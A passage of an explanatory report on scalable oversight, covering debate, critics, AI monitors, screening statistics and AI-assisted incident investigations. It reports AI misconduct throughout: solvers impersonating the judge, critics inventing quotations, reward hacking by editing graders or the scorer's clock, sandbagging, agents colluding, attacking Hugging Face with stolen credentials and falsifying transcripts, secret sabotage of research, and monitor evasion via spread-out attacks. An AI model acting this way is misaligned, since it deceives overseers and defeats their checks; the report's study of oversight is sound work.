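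A judge also has to be able to confirm a flaw when someone points it out. Kenton and his co-authors read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument.

People may benefit from debate more than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, with no text hidden from the judges. About half the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet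 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so there were few mistakes for debate to correct and many right answers that it could change to wrong ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs than that debate can't help an AI judge with work beyond its ability.

Combining people's judgments by weighted vote also raised their accuracy, from 46 to 65 per cent. No way of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. In panels of similar models, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, while in mixed panels they were more likely to correct a wrong answer.

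The weakest judges may do better if the strong models resolve their disagreements before presenting a result. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models do this step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 per cent but reduced that of two stronger judges by about 3 per cent. It also removes the opponent who would object in a debate, so if both models have the same blind spot, or the same reason to hide something, they can agree on a wrong answer without being challenged.

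### One critique instead of a debate

A critic only has to point out faults. OpenAI's CriticGPT did this in 2024 for people reviewing model-written code. Such critiques helped people find flaws in code and summaries, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that larger models were better critics, but that their own answers were harder to criticise. A developer may therefore need a critic about as capable as the supervised model.

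*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In one of the two conditions, the same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving every answer.

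| Strong model (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Task | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
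| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

The first pair matches Anthropic's arrangement in February 2026, when Opus 4.5 monitored Opus 4.6, although solving puzzles is very different from reading an agent's records.

In the three pairs that improved, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. For training, approving fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake. When the critics made errors, they mostly approved wrong answers rather than inventing faults.

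Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition was met in the last two pairs. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more, but a developer can test both beforehand on answers it has already marked.

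A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. In the pairs that improved, removing the rebuttals left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged. On the code tasks, replacing the critic with a second adviser didn't close the gap, so the benefit came from the independent check, not just from more text.

All these critics were copies of the model they criticised. If a critic acted to protect a copy of itself, it could agree with the answer, and the judge would have no objection to check. A separately trained critic could avoid this. *DeepCritic* (2025) trained a maths critic on about 4,500 detailed critiques and then with reinforcement learning, and reported promising results in using it to improve the reasoning of more capable models.

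### When the model trains against the judge

Most of these experiments prompted the models to argue but didn't train them to win. Training gives a model many chances to find the judge's weaknesses, as the work on reward overoptimization showed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could protect a judge during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model's verdicts supply the reward.

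A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on hard maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

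Without the critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising as accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

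Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 without it. Training on correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without debate and training on correct answers. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the problems on its own. Using that score as the baseline, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, gives a PGR of 0.56 without debate and 0.76 with it. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

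The critic had to be restrained too. Without a word limit, it won almost every exchange by writing at length, because the judge mistook length for good argument. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. In a similar project by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

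A weaker judge was easier to fool. When the judge could not reason before answering and had to answer in fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver rebut the critic brought its accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals can therefore be useful in training, even though they added nothing to the single verdicts that Elasky and colleagues studied.

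An honest critic may also struggle to persuade the judge. When the researchers trained the critic on correct labels, it learned to recognise wrong solutions, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. Maths is also a favourable test, since each problem has a definite answer. An AI judge might find it much harder to distinguish a sound argument from a merely persuasive one in work such as research planning.

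### Smaller parts and clearer solutions

Splitting a task lets the supervisor check one piece at a time, as in the scheme Christiano and colleagues proposed. This method works less well for faults in how the pieces fit together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing safety research could combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion.

Suppose three tests each miss one dangerous model in ten, and they all miss the same ones. A summary written as if the tests were independent would put the chance of a dangerous model passing all three at one in a thousand, when it is really one in ten. Someone who checked the three test reports separately would find nothing wrong.

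An agent could also hide an attack by spreading it over several innocent-looking changes. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which monitors still missed such attacks even when they could read more of the project's history. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes did much better. As part of a group of monitors, it cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93 to 47 per cent. A supervisor that splits up a task should therefore also record and check how the parts depend on one another.

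A developer can also train the strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can follow. In the prover-verifier games that Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, a prover model writes solutions and a small verifier model evaluates them. Repeated rounds of training make the prover's reasoning easier to check. The supervisor receives a clearer solution and doesn't need another model's opinion of it. But the method optimizes for readable reasoning, which can still lead to a false conclusion.

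Constraints on how a model writes can also make it less accurate. In the debate-training project, Kenton and colleagues had the solver write its solutions in numbered steps of limited length, with no critic. Accuracy peaked below the level reached without this format, then fell quickly. They suspect the format diverted the model's effort from the maths. However, this experiment only imposed a formatting rule and didn't train the solver against a verifier that checked each step.

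The judge in that project was also asked only whether the final answer was correct. A solution can contain an error and still reach the right answer, so finding a wrong step wasn't enough, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. Rejecting any solution with a faulty step would make checking easier, but it would also reject some right answers.

### More reasoning to read, and more time to think

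A supervisor that reads the supervised model's chain of thought can find plans that the model's actions don't reveal. In the SHADE-Arena tests, Opus 4.8 missed more of Mythos 5.1's harmful tasks when it couldn't read the reasoning. But the chain of thought can leave out what influenced the model, or contain a justification written after the decision.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) attributes the mixed results to the chain of thought serving two purposes. Training shapes it to help the model produce a high-scoring answer, but a monitor uses it to predict something else, such as whether the answer is deceptive. The monitor succeeds only if the text contains the information it needs in readable form. The paper's extra training improved monitoring on three benchmarks. It did not use any monitor's verdicts, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade.

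Reading a model's reasoning is most useful for catching harmful actions that the model can't carry out without thinking them through. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that even then, monitoring fails if the model reasons in code or doesn't write its reasoning down. An action simple enough to need no written plan may leave no trace in the text.

The supervisor can also spend more time reasoning, but results have been inconsistent. Reasoning before answering helped Apollo Research's small monitors. In the 2024 debate experiments, it made no difference to judges' accuracy or reduced it, perhaps because the judges followed their own weaker reasoning instead of the debaters'. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) listed giving monitors more compute as a subject for future work.

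In the 2026 training experiments, the judge that couldn't reason before judging was much easier to exploit. The researchers had also shortened its replies, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the lost reasoning. The solver and critic were learning to win that judge's approval, whereas the debaters in 2024 were not. Reasoning may therefore matter most when the supervised model is learning to exploit the judge.

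### Telling the supervisor what to compare

More thinking can't give a monitor evidence that is missing from the record. Xu's monitors improved greatly when told to check whether a detail was of the right kind, but that check can't catch an assistant giving a customer another person's plausible address. To catch that error, the monitor needs something to compare the address with.

One source of evidence is a second run, in which the system handles the same request with different data for the other customers. If the address changes, it probably came from one of those customers. Xu tested monitors with and without such evidence, and with and without an explicit rule for using it.

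| What the monitor has | Balanced accuracy without a rule | Balanced accuracy with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine a second run) |
| The record and a real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The record and the customer's true details | 68.2% | 100% |

The monitors needed both the evidence and the rule. When they had to predict the second run's result without seeing it, they were right only 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four possible values. They usually repeated the value they had already seen. When Xu let monitors answer that they couldn't verify a case, they did so in only 12.6 per cent of the cases where that was the right answer.

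A rule also limits what the monitor looks for. When Xu told monitors to compare just the detail the customer had requested, they caught 99.7 per cent of leaks in that detail but only 1.4 per cent of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When told to flag any difference, they caught 90.4 per cent of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7 per cent of harmless replies, because a model rarely words a reply the same way twice.

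Instructions that work well for one fault may not work for another. Xu used the same approach to detect whether a model changed its verdict to agree with the user. Balanced accuracy averaged 84 per cent, but individual monitors scored from 50 to 100 per cent, and GPT-4o's score fell from 99 to 89 per cent when it was given the rule.

Poor instructions can also make another aid look more helpful than it is. In the critique experiments, simpler instructions raised the Qwen judge's score without a critic and cut the critic's apparent benefit from 14.0 points to 7.3. Developers should therefore improve the instructions before adding critics or debates.

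### Setting incentives when nobody can check the work

Sometimes a supervisor can't judge the work at all but can tell which way the supervised model is biased. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses economic theory to examine what such a supervisor could achieve by controlling what the model may do or what it gains from doing it.

In their simplified model, the right action is a number *θ* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the strong agent sees *θ*. If the agent takes action *a*, the human's loss is

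(*a* − *θ*)².

The agent has a bias *b* and would prefer the action *θ* + *b*. The monitor has a bias *w* and would prefer *θ* + *w*. The monitor can see the agent's bias, perhaps by reading its chain of thought, but can't see *θ*.

The human can give the monitor one of three powers. The first is to approve the agent's action or impose a fixed action of ½. The second is to limit the range of actions the agent may take. The third is to set the agent's rewards. A monitor with this third power adds a reward of −2(*b* − *w*)*a*, which makes *θ* + *w* the agent's preferred action. The table shows the human's average loss when the monitor's own bias is 0.1.

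| Monitor's power | Loss if the agent is unbiased | Loss if the agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or impose a fixed action | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the range of actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets rewards replaces the agent's bias with its own. This helps if the agent is badly biased but does harm if the agent is unbiased. With these numbers, the human should let the monitor only approve or reject if the chance of a biased agent is below about 9 per cent, and let it set rewards if the chance is above about 12 per cent. Between the two, limiting the range is best.

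The approval case also shows how a biased monitor can fail. Imposing the fixed action would give the human an average loss of 0.083, less than the 0.090 from the biased agent. The monitor approves the agent anyway because it is biased in the same direction.

Bergemann and colleagues then design a menu of rewards that removes both biases. The monitor reports the agent's bias as *b̂*, and the agent receives a reward of −2*b̂a* for ordinary actions. The agent therefore acts as if its bias were *b* − *b̂*, so it chooses *θ* if the report is honest. A monitor with a positive bias would be tempted to understate the agent's bias, so that the agent is left with the bias the monitor prefers.

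To prevent this, every option on the menu also rewards two extreme actions, far above and below the normal range. The rewards are just large enough that the agent avoids these actions after an honest report but sometimes takes one after a false report. The monitor would lose more from those cases than it could gain by lying. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the monitor then does best by reporting honestly, as long as the human knows a limit on how biased the monitor could be.

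The proof assumes that the monitor can read the agent's bias exactly. If the monitor misjudged the bias by 0.05, the agent would take an extreme action about 5 per cent of the time. In a real system, the developer might never be able to allow an action extreme enough to deter the monitor. The theory also assumes that the agent has stable preferences and responds to rewards as calculated, which may not be true of a language model.

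Experiments with agents suggest that rewards need to be backed by some checking. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a bonus for unverified success changed the actual success rate by only 0.3 percentage points, while the agent claimed success and collected the bonus. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues report in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) that adapting a coding system's rewards over time substantially reduced made-up incorrect attempts compared with fixed rewards.

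### Which aid suits which gap

A developer can find out why a supervisor fails by retesting it on cases with known answers that it got wrong. If it judges them correctly after receiving a missing document or a second run, it lacked information. If a specific instruction is enough, it wasn't using the evidence it had. If neither helps, the developer can point out the fault and see whether the supervisor can confirm it.

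| What limits the supervisor | Aid to try first | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks a document or a result | Supply the document or a second run | The supervisor has no rule for using it |
| The relevant text is too long for it to read | Debate with verified quotations | Neither debater quotes the decisive passage |
| It overlooks evidence in the record | Specific instructions | The fault is outside what they cover |
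| It can confirm a fault but not find it | One independent critique | It repeats the critic's opinion without checking |
| It can't follow the solution | Training the strong model to write checkable solutions | The strong model may become less accurate |
| The task is too large to check at once | Splitting it, with a record of how the parts connect | The fault lies in the combination |
| The supervised model is training to win its approval | A critic trained alongside, with a word limit | The critic learns to invent faults |
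| It can see the model's bias but can't judge the work | Limits on actions, or rewards | It misreads the bias or has one of its own |

Documents, second runs and instructions are the safest aids to start with because they don't depend on the new model's honesty. Critiques and debates usually depend on it, since the new model or a copy of it supplies the arguments. If the supervisor can't confirm a fault even when someone points it out, more argument is unlikely to help, and the developer needs a more capable judge.

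## Screening more work than people can read

Better instructions and independent critiques can help a supervisor judge a difficult record, but they don't reduce the number of records. To handle the volume, companies screen the records, as Anthropic did in its checks on Mythos Preview. In the simplest version, a model scores every record and people read only those above a threshold. Some companies add steps; OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response, from probes of the agent's internal activity to an automated investigation.

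### Rare faults and false alarms

A screening model that does well in tests can send people far more false alarms than they can handle, because serious faults are rare. Suppose a company has a million records, of which 100 are bad, and a model with a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The model flags 80 of the bad records and misses 20. It also flags 5 per cent of the 999,900 good ones, which is 49,995. People receive 50,075 flags, of which only about one in 626 is a bad record. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 8,350 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person.

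The share of flags that are genuine is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of records that are bad, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. When *p* is very small, the workload depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising the recall to 100 per cent would add only 20 flags to the 50,075. The table shows what happens to the same million records if the false-positive rate falls and the recall stays at 80 per cent.

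| False-positive rate | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are genuine | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 50,075 | 0.16% | 8,350 hours |
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,079 | 0.8% | 1,680 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,080 | 7.4% | 180 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 180 | 44% | 30 hours |

In practice, recall would probably fall. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but a higher threshold also misses bad records with middling scores.

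A company can instead have a second model reread the flagged records. If that model keeps 90 per cent of the bad records and 5 per cent of the false alarms, people review about 2,570 records, 72 of them bad, in roughly 430 hours. But it also discards eight bad records that the first model flagged. Unlike two monitors that both read everything, a chain misses a bad record if either model misses it.

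The reduction in reading also depends on the second model not repeating the first one's mistakes. Both might flag an authorised security test as an attack, for example. If the second model kept half of the false alarms instead of 5 per cent, people would still have about 25,000 records to read.

### How well AI auditors do on labelled records

METR's *MALT* (2025) is a set of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR built it because it had begun to use AI monitors in its own evaluations and had no labelled data to test them on. METR concentrated on two faults, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its scorer in a way the designers didn't intend. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, for instance to hide an ability that might lead a developer to restrict the model.

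To find reward hacking, METR searched existing transcripts for suspicious scores and telltale words, and people then checked each case. This produced 103 unprompted examples. METR found no severe unprompted sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them on false grounds or otherwise hold back. Another model then edited Claude's reasoning to remove any mention of these instructions.

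Each monitor read a transcript in pieces and scored it from 0 to 10. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, about the most METR's staff could handle during an evaluation, the best monitors caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson reran the test with METR's prompt. They used two of the original auditors (GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At the same false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging. Every auditor recognised a case in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that graded its work so that every submission passed.

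The newer auditors seem to have had little advantage. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, the older GPT-5 caught 98 per cent of the reward hacking, and detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71 to 81 per cent. GPT-5 had also been METR's best monitor in 2025, so a newer model can't explain the rise from 87 to 98 per cent. Some of the rise may be chance, since the 87 per cent was measured on 103 cases and is uncertain by six or seven points either way.

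This is good news for a company that wants to keep an older auditor, but the test doesn't include the capability gap such a company would face. The agents in MALT date from 2025 or earlier, so none was a generation ahead of GPT-5. Newer agents may also reveal less. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected.

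Losing access to an agent's reasoning would hurt detection of some faults more than others. When METR hid the reasoning from the monitors, detection of sandbagging fell, but detection of reward hacking hardly changed because the cheating usually appears in the code. Rewriting the reasoning to be vaguer, shorter or in a mixture of languages made little difference. However, the rewritten versions still contained much of the original content, so an agent that left its intention out of its reasoning would be a harder test.

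METR warns that real sandbagging may be impossible to detect in a single transcript, because a model that imitates a weaker one seems to fail honestly. A developer would have to compare the model's results across many tasks and look for abilities that appear in some but not in others.

The monitors also missed some obvious cases. One agent, told to make a program run faster, altered the clock that the scorer used, so that each run seemed to take a thousandth of its real time. OpenAI's o4-mini scored the transcript 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. No threshold above 0 would have caught this case. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so adjusting the threshold may achieve little in general.

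METR also reports AUROC, a common summary of a monitor's performance. It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad record higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. These high figures describe typical records, but when faults are rare, the workload depends on the few good records that look most suspicious.

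MALT is too small to measure a very low rate of false alarms. People had checked 1,014 of its good transcripts. A monitor that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 false alarms in a million good records. To show that the rate was below 0.01 per cent, a developer would need to run the monitor on about 30,000 good records without a false alarm. MALT has another 8,229 transcripts that METR presumes are good, but METR expects about 6 per cent of those labels to be wrong.

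Some newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, couldn't be tested because they refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A company that screens records this way should count every refusal as an unread record. If its software treats a missing score as zero, records alarming enough to trigger a refusal will pass as clean.

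### Counting faults without finding them all

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every bad case, but are extremely useful for measuring how common a fault is. A count can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong, as long as the developer knows how often the monitor makes each kind of mistake. The monitor flags a share *r* of the bad records and a share *f* of the good ones, so its overall flag rate is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives

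true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Suppose a monitor with a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent flags 800 of 10,000 records, or 8 per cent. The true rate of bad records is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), which is 4 per cent, or 400 records. The monitor flagged about 320 of them, along with 480 good ones, and missed 80, which the formula can't identify. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

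Counts are also useful for following a trend. One purpose of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which evaluated 8,600 real coding transcripts, was to monitor whether misbehaviour is becoming more or less common. A comparison between two periods is easier than a single estimate, because most of the uncertainty about false alarms cancels out:

change in true rate = change in flag rate / (recall − false-positive rate).

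If the flag rate in the example rose from 8 to 9.5 per cent, the true rate would have risen by two percentage points, provided the monitor's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. A new agent could change both.

The correction fails when faults are very rare. In the example with a million records, the monitor flags 5.0075 per cent of them. If the developer thought the false-positive rate was 4.9 per cent instead of 5, the formula would give about 1,430 bad records instead of 100. At 5.1 per cent, it would give a negative number. Measuring the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take more than 180,000 good records.

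A set the size of MALT's 1,014 checked transcripts would measure a false-positive rate of 5 per cent to within about 1.3 points. The estimate of 4 per cent could then be anything from about 2 to 6 per cent. That is precise enough to show that a fault is common and needs attention, but not that a catastrophic fault is absent.

OpenTools gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for 2,000 real catches. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, this would mean that 3 or 4 per cent of the records were bad. If only one record in 10,000 were bad, as in the example with a million records, there would be about 625 false alarms for each real catch.

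### AI agents investigating AI agents

An investigator has to work out what happened and why, which is harder than scoring a record. METR had to do this in the $400,000 investigation mentioned earlier. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

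Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how much they had to rely on AI to find it. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the 1,300 transcripts in length to 10,000 novels. At six hours a novel, one person would need about 30 years of full-time work to read them.

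The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents read the full set twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. They listed the most relevant passages and rated their importance. Other agents then studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions.

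The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators struggled to keep up. They didn't have time to read and use the results of some searches. They also found the reports hard to understand, and the reports often didn't highlight the most important findings.

The analysis agents also made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later search for this falsification found at least 96 transcripts with false entries, but the investigators then found several cases that it had missed.

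GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because "the board", meaning the other agents taking part in the attack, had approved the change.

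Changing the instructions given to a reviewer may reduce this sort of error. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which persuasion led AI auditors to falsely report compliance 12 per cent of the time. A reminder to stay independent and not to accept confidence or a polished explanation as evidence cut this to 4 per cent. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by changing their own prompts, and think such changes could partly fix many of the problems they met.

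The analysis agents failed in these ways even though they were, according to Greenblatt, about as capable as the agents in the incident. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others ran on a research model that the investigators couldn't use. An older model would have had just as much material to read and been less able to follow it, though it might have been easier to trust.

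The investigators wrote that they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied or deliberately misled them. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident that they would have noticed any. The same model had knowingly joined other agents in forbidden activity during the incident, and the investigators thought that reading about this might make an analysis agent more inclined to collude.

They defend using AI anyway by saying that a similar investigation in the time they had would otherwise have been "completely infeasible". They also believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. The defence is convincing for an urgent investigation, where the alternative was to leave nearly all the transcripts unread. It is weaker for routine monitoring, where a company can decide how many agents to run and how much to spend checking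 them.

Incomplete data caused some of the difficulty. On their second visit, the investigators had transcripts covering only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. They didn't learn of the falsified entries, or how the agents had divided up the work, until the third visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts.

Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", and *How good are slop-vestigators* tested how well AI models do it. It used another incident, in which OpenAI agents left messages on an obscure German wiki. Human researchers had already investigated that incident and published their report and data. The paper gave twelve AI models the wiki's logs and asked each to write a report. Seventy per cent of a model's score came from how many findings, out of 38, it shared with the human report, and 30 per cent came from how well its summary conveyed the main story.

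| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Opus 4.8 took over partway through some runs) | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% |

GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it was bad at choosing what to put in the report. When the researchers asked for a report of 5,000 words instead of 3,000 or fewer, Astra's coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points, the largest gain of any model they tested. More time usually helped too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29 per cent with ten minutes and 48.6 per cent with two hours.

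The test measures overlap with the human report, so a model gets no credit for a true finding that the people missed or left out. A score of about half therefore doesn't mean that half of a report was wrong. The logs also contained no agent transcripts, so the models couldn't be misled by an agent's reasoning the way GPT-5.6 Sol was. The result still suggests that a company should not rely on a single AI report for a full account of an incident.

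### Checking the supervisor

For rare faults, planting known failures among the real records is the only practical way to measure recall, and it adds little work. In the example with a million records, 140 planted cases would add about 110 flags to the 50,075. But realistic cases can be hard to make. METR's instructed examples of sandbagging were often obvious, and it warns that its results may overstate how well monitors would do against a more careful agent.

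In an investigation, a developer could plant a misleading statement instead of a fault, such as a note in which an agent claims permission for something forbidden. The developer could then check whether the reviewer repeats the claim as fact. This would test for the kind of mistake GPT-5.6 Sol made about the board's approval.

People should also judge a sample of records before they see the AI's verdict. *How good are slop-vestigators* used Fable 5.1 to grade the reports. Its grades for individual findings came within 0.1 of the researchers' in 26 of 30 cases, but the researchers had already seen its grades and had adjusted some of their own where they disagreed. The summary comparisons are much better evidence that the grader works, because the researchers graded the summaries before seeing Fable 5.1's grades. It agreed with 91 per cent of their clear preferences between two summaries.

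The sample should include records that the monitor passed, but a random sample is unlikely to find rare faults. In the example, the monitor passes 949,925 records, of which 20 are bad. A reader who checks 1,000 of them at random has about a 2 per cent chance of finding a bad one. Random sampling works better for common faults. If the monitor were missing a fault in one of every hundred records it passed, the same reader could expect to find about ten examples.

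A second reviewer is most useful if it relies on different evidence from the first. In the Hugging Face case, a second analysis agent examined the same conduct and found a worse excuse for it. METR, by contrast, found some of its reward hacking by looking for scores that seemed too good, which doesn't require anyone to interpret what the agent wrote. A simple program that tracks scores, changed files or network traffic isn't affected by an agent's explanation. But it will miss anything outside the patterns it checks for, so it should supplement the AI reviewer rather than replace it.

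Changing a record's apparent author, as in Anthropic's leniency test, can also show whether an investigator model favors its own company. In the wiki test, researchers replaced references to OpenAI and GPT with Anthropic and Claude. OpenAI's models were less likely than the others to attribute the agents to an AI company in either version, and the researchers found no statistically significant bias towards a model's own company. If they had used only the original names, they could easily have mistaken this general reluctance for loyalty.

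Reviewers should support every important claim with an exact quotation and its location. Software can confirm that the quotation is in the record, and a person can then read the text around it. This catches invented evidence but not omissions. The Hugging Face investigators also found short passages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding text, which takes time to read. About 7 per cent of their transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, so even an accurate quotation can be false. Where possible, a developer should compare the transcript with a log that the agent could not alter.

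Some questions have definite answers that can be checked directly. To test how complete their set of transcripts was, the investigators took 100 random messages and had an analysis agent look for the author of each. It found the likely author of 99. The investigators also had to reconstruct when each action happened. Their estimates were within a few minutes of 20 exact times from OpenAI. In a larger test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

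They had no comparable check on the agents' motives, where a reviewer's sympathies could do the most harm. Asking the reviewer directly may help a little. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged AI research it objected to and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only when asked directly what it had done. A developer can therefore routinely ask a reviewer what it changed, skipped or could not read, though a denial would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

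## When checking takes people longer than production

When AI models do most of the screening, people still have to read some of the work, including what the monitors flagged and a sample of what they passed. Plans for supervising AI usually assume that people can keep up because checking work is easier than doing it.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended this assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He pointed out that football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, and that buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also cited NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where he estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review. Two committees that judged the same papers still made the same decision on 77 per cent of them.

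Chance alone could produce much of that agreement. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed on 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5 per cent, of them. The real committees were only about 39 per cent of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both may have missed the same flaw.

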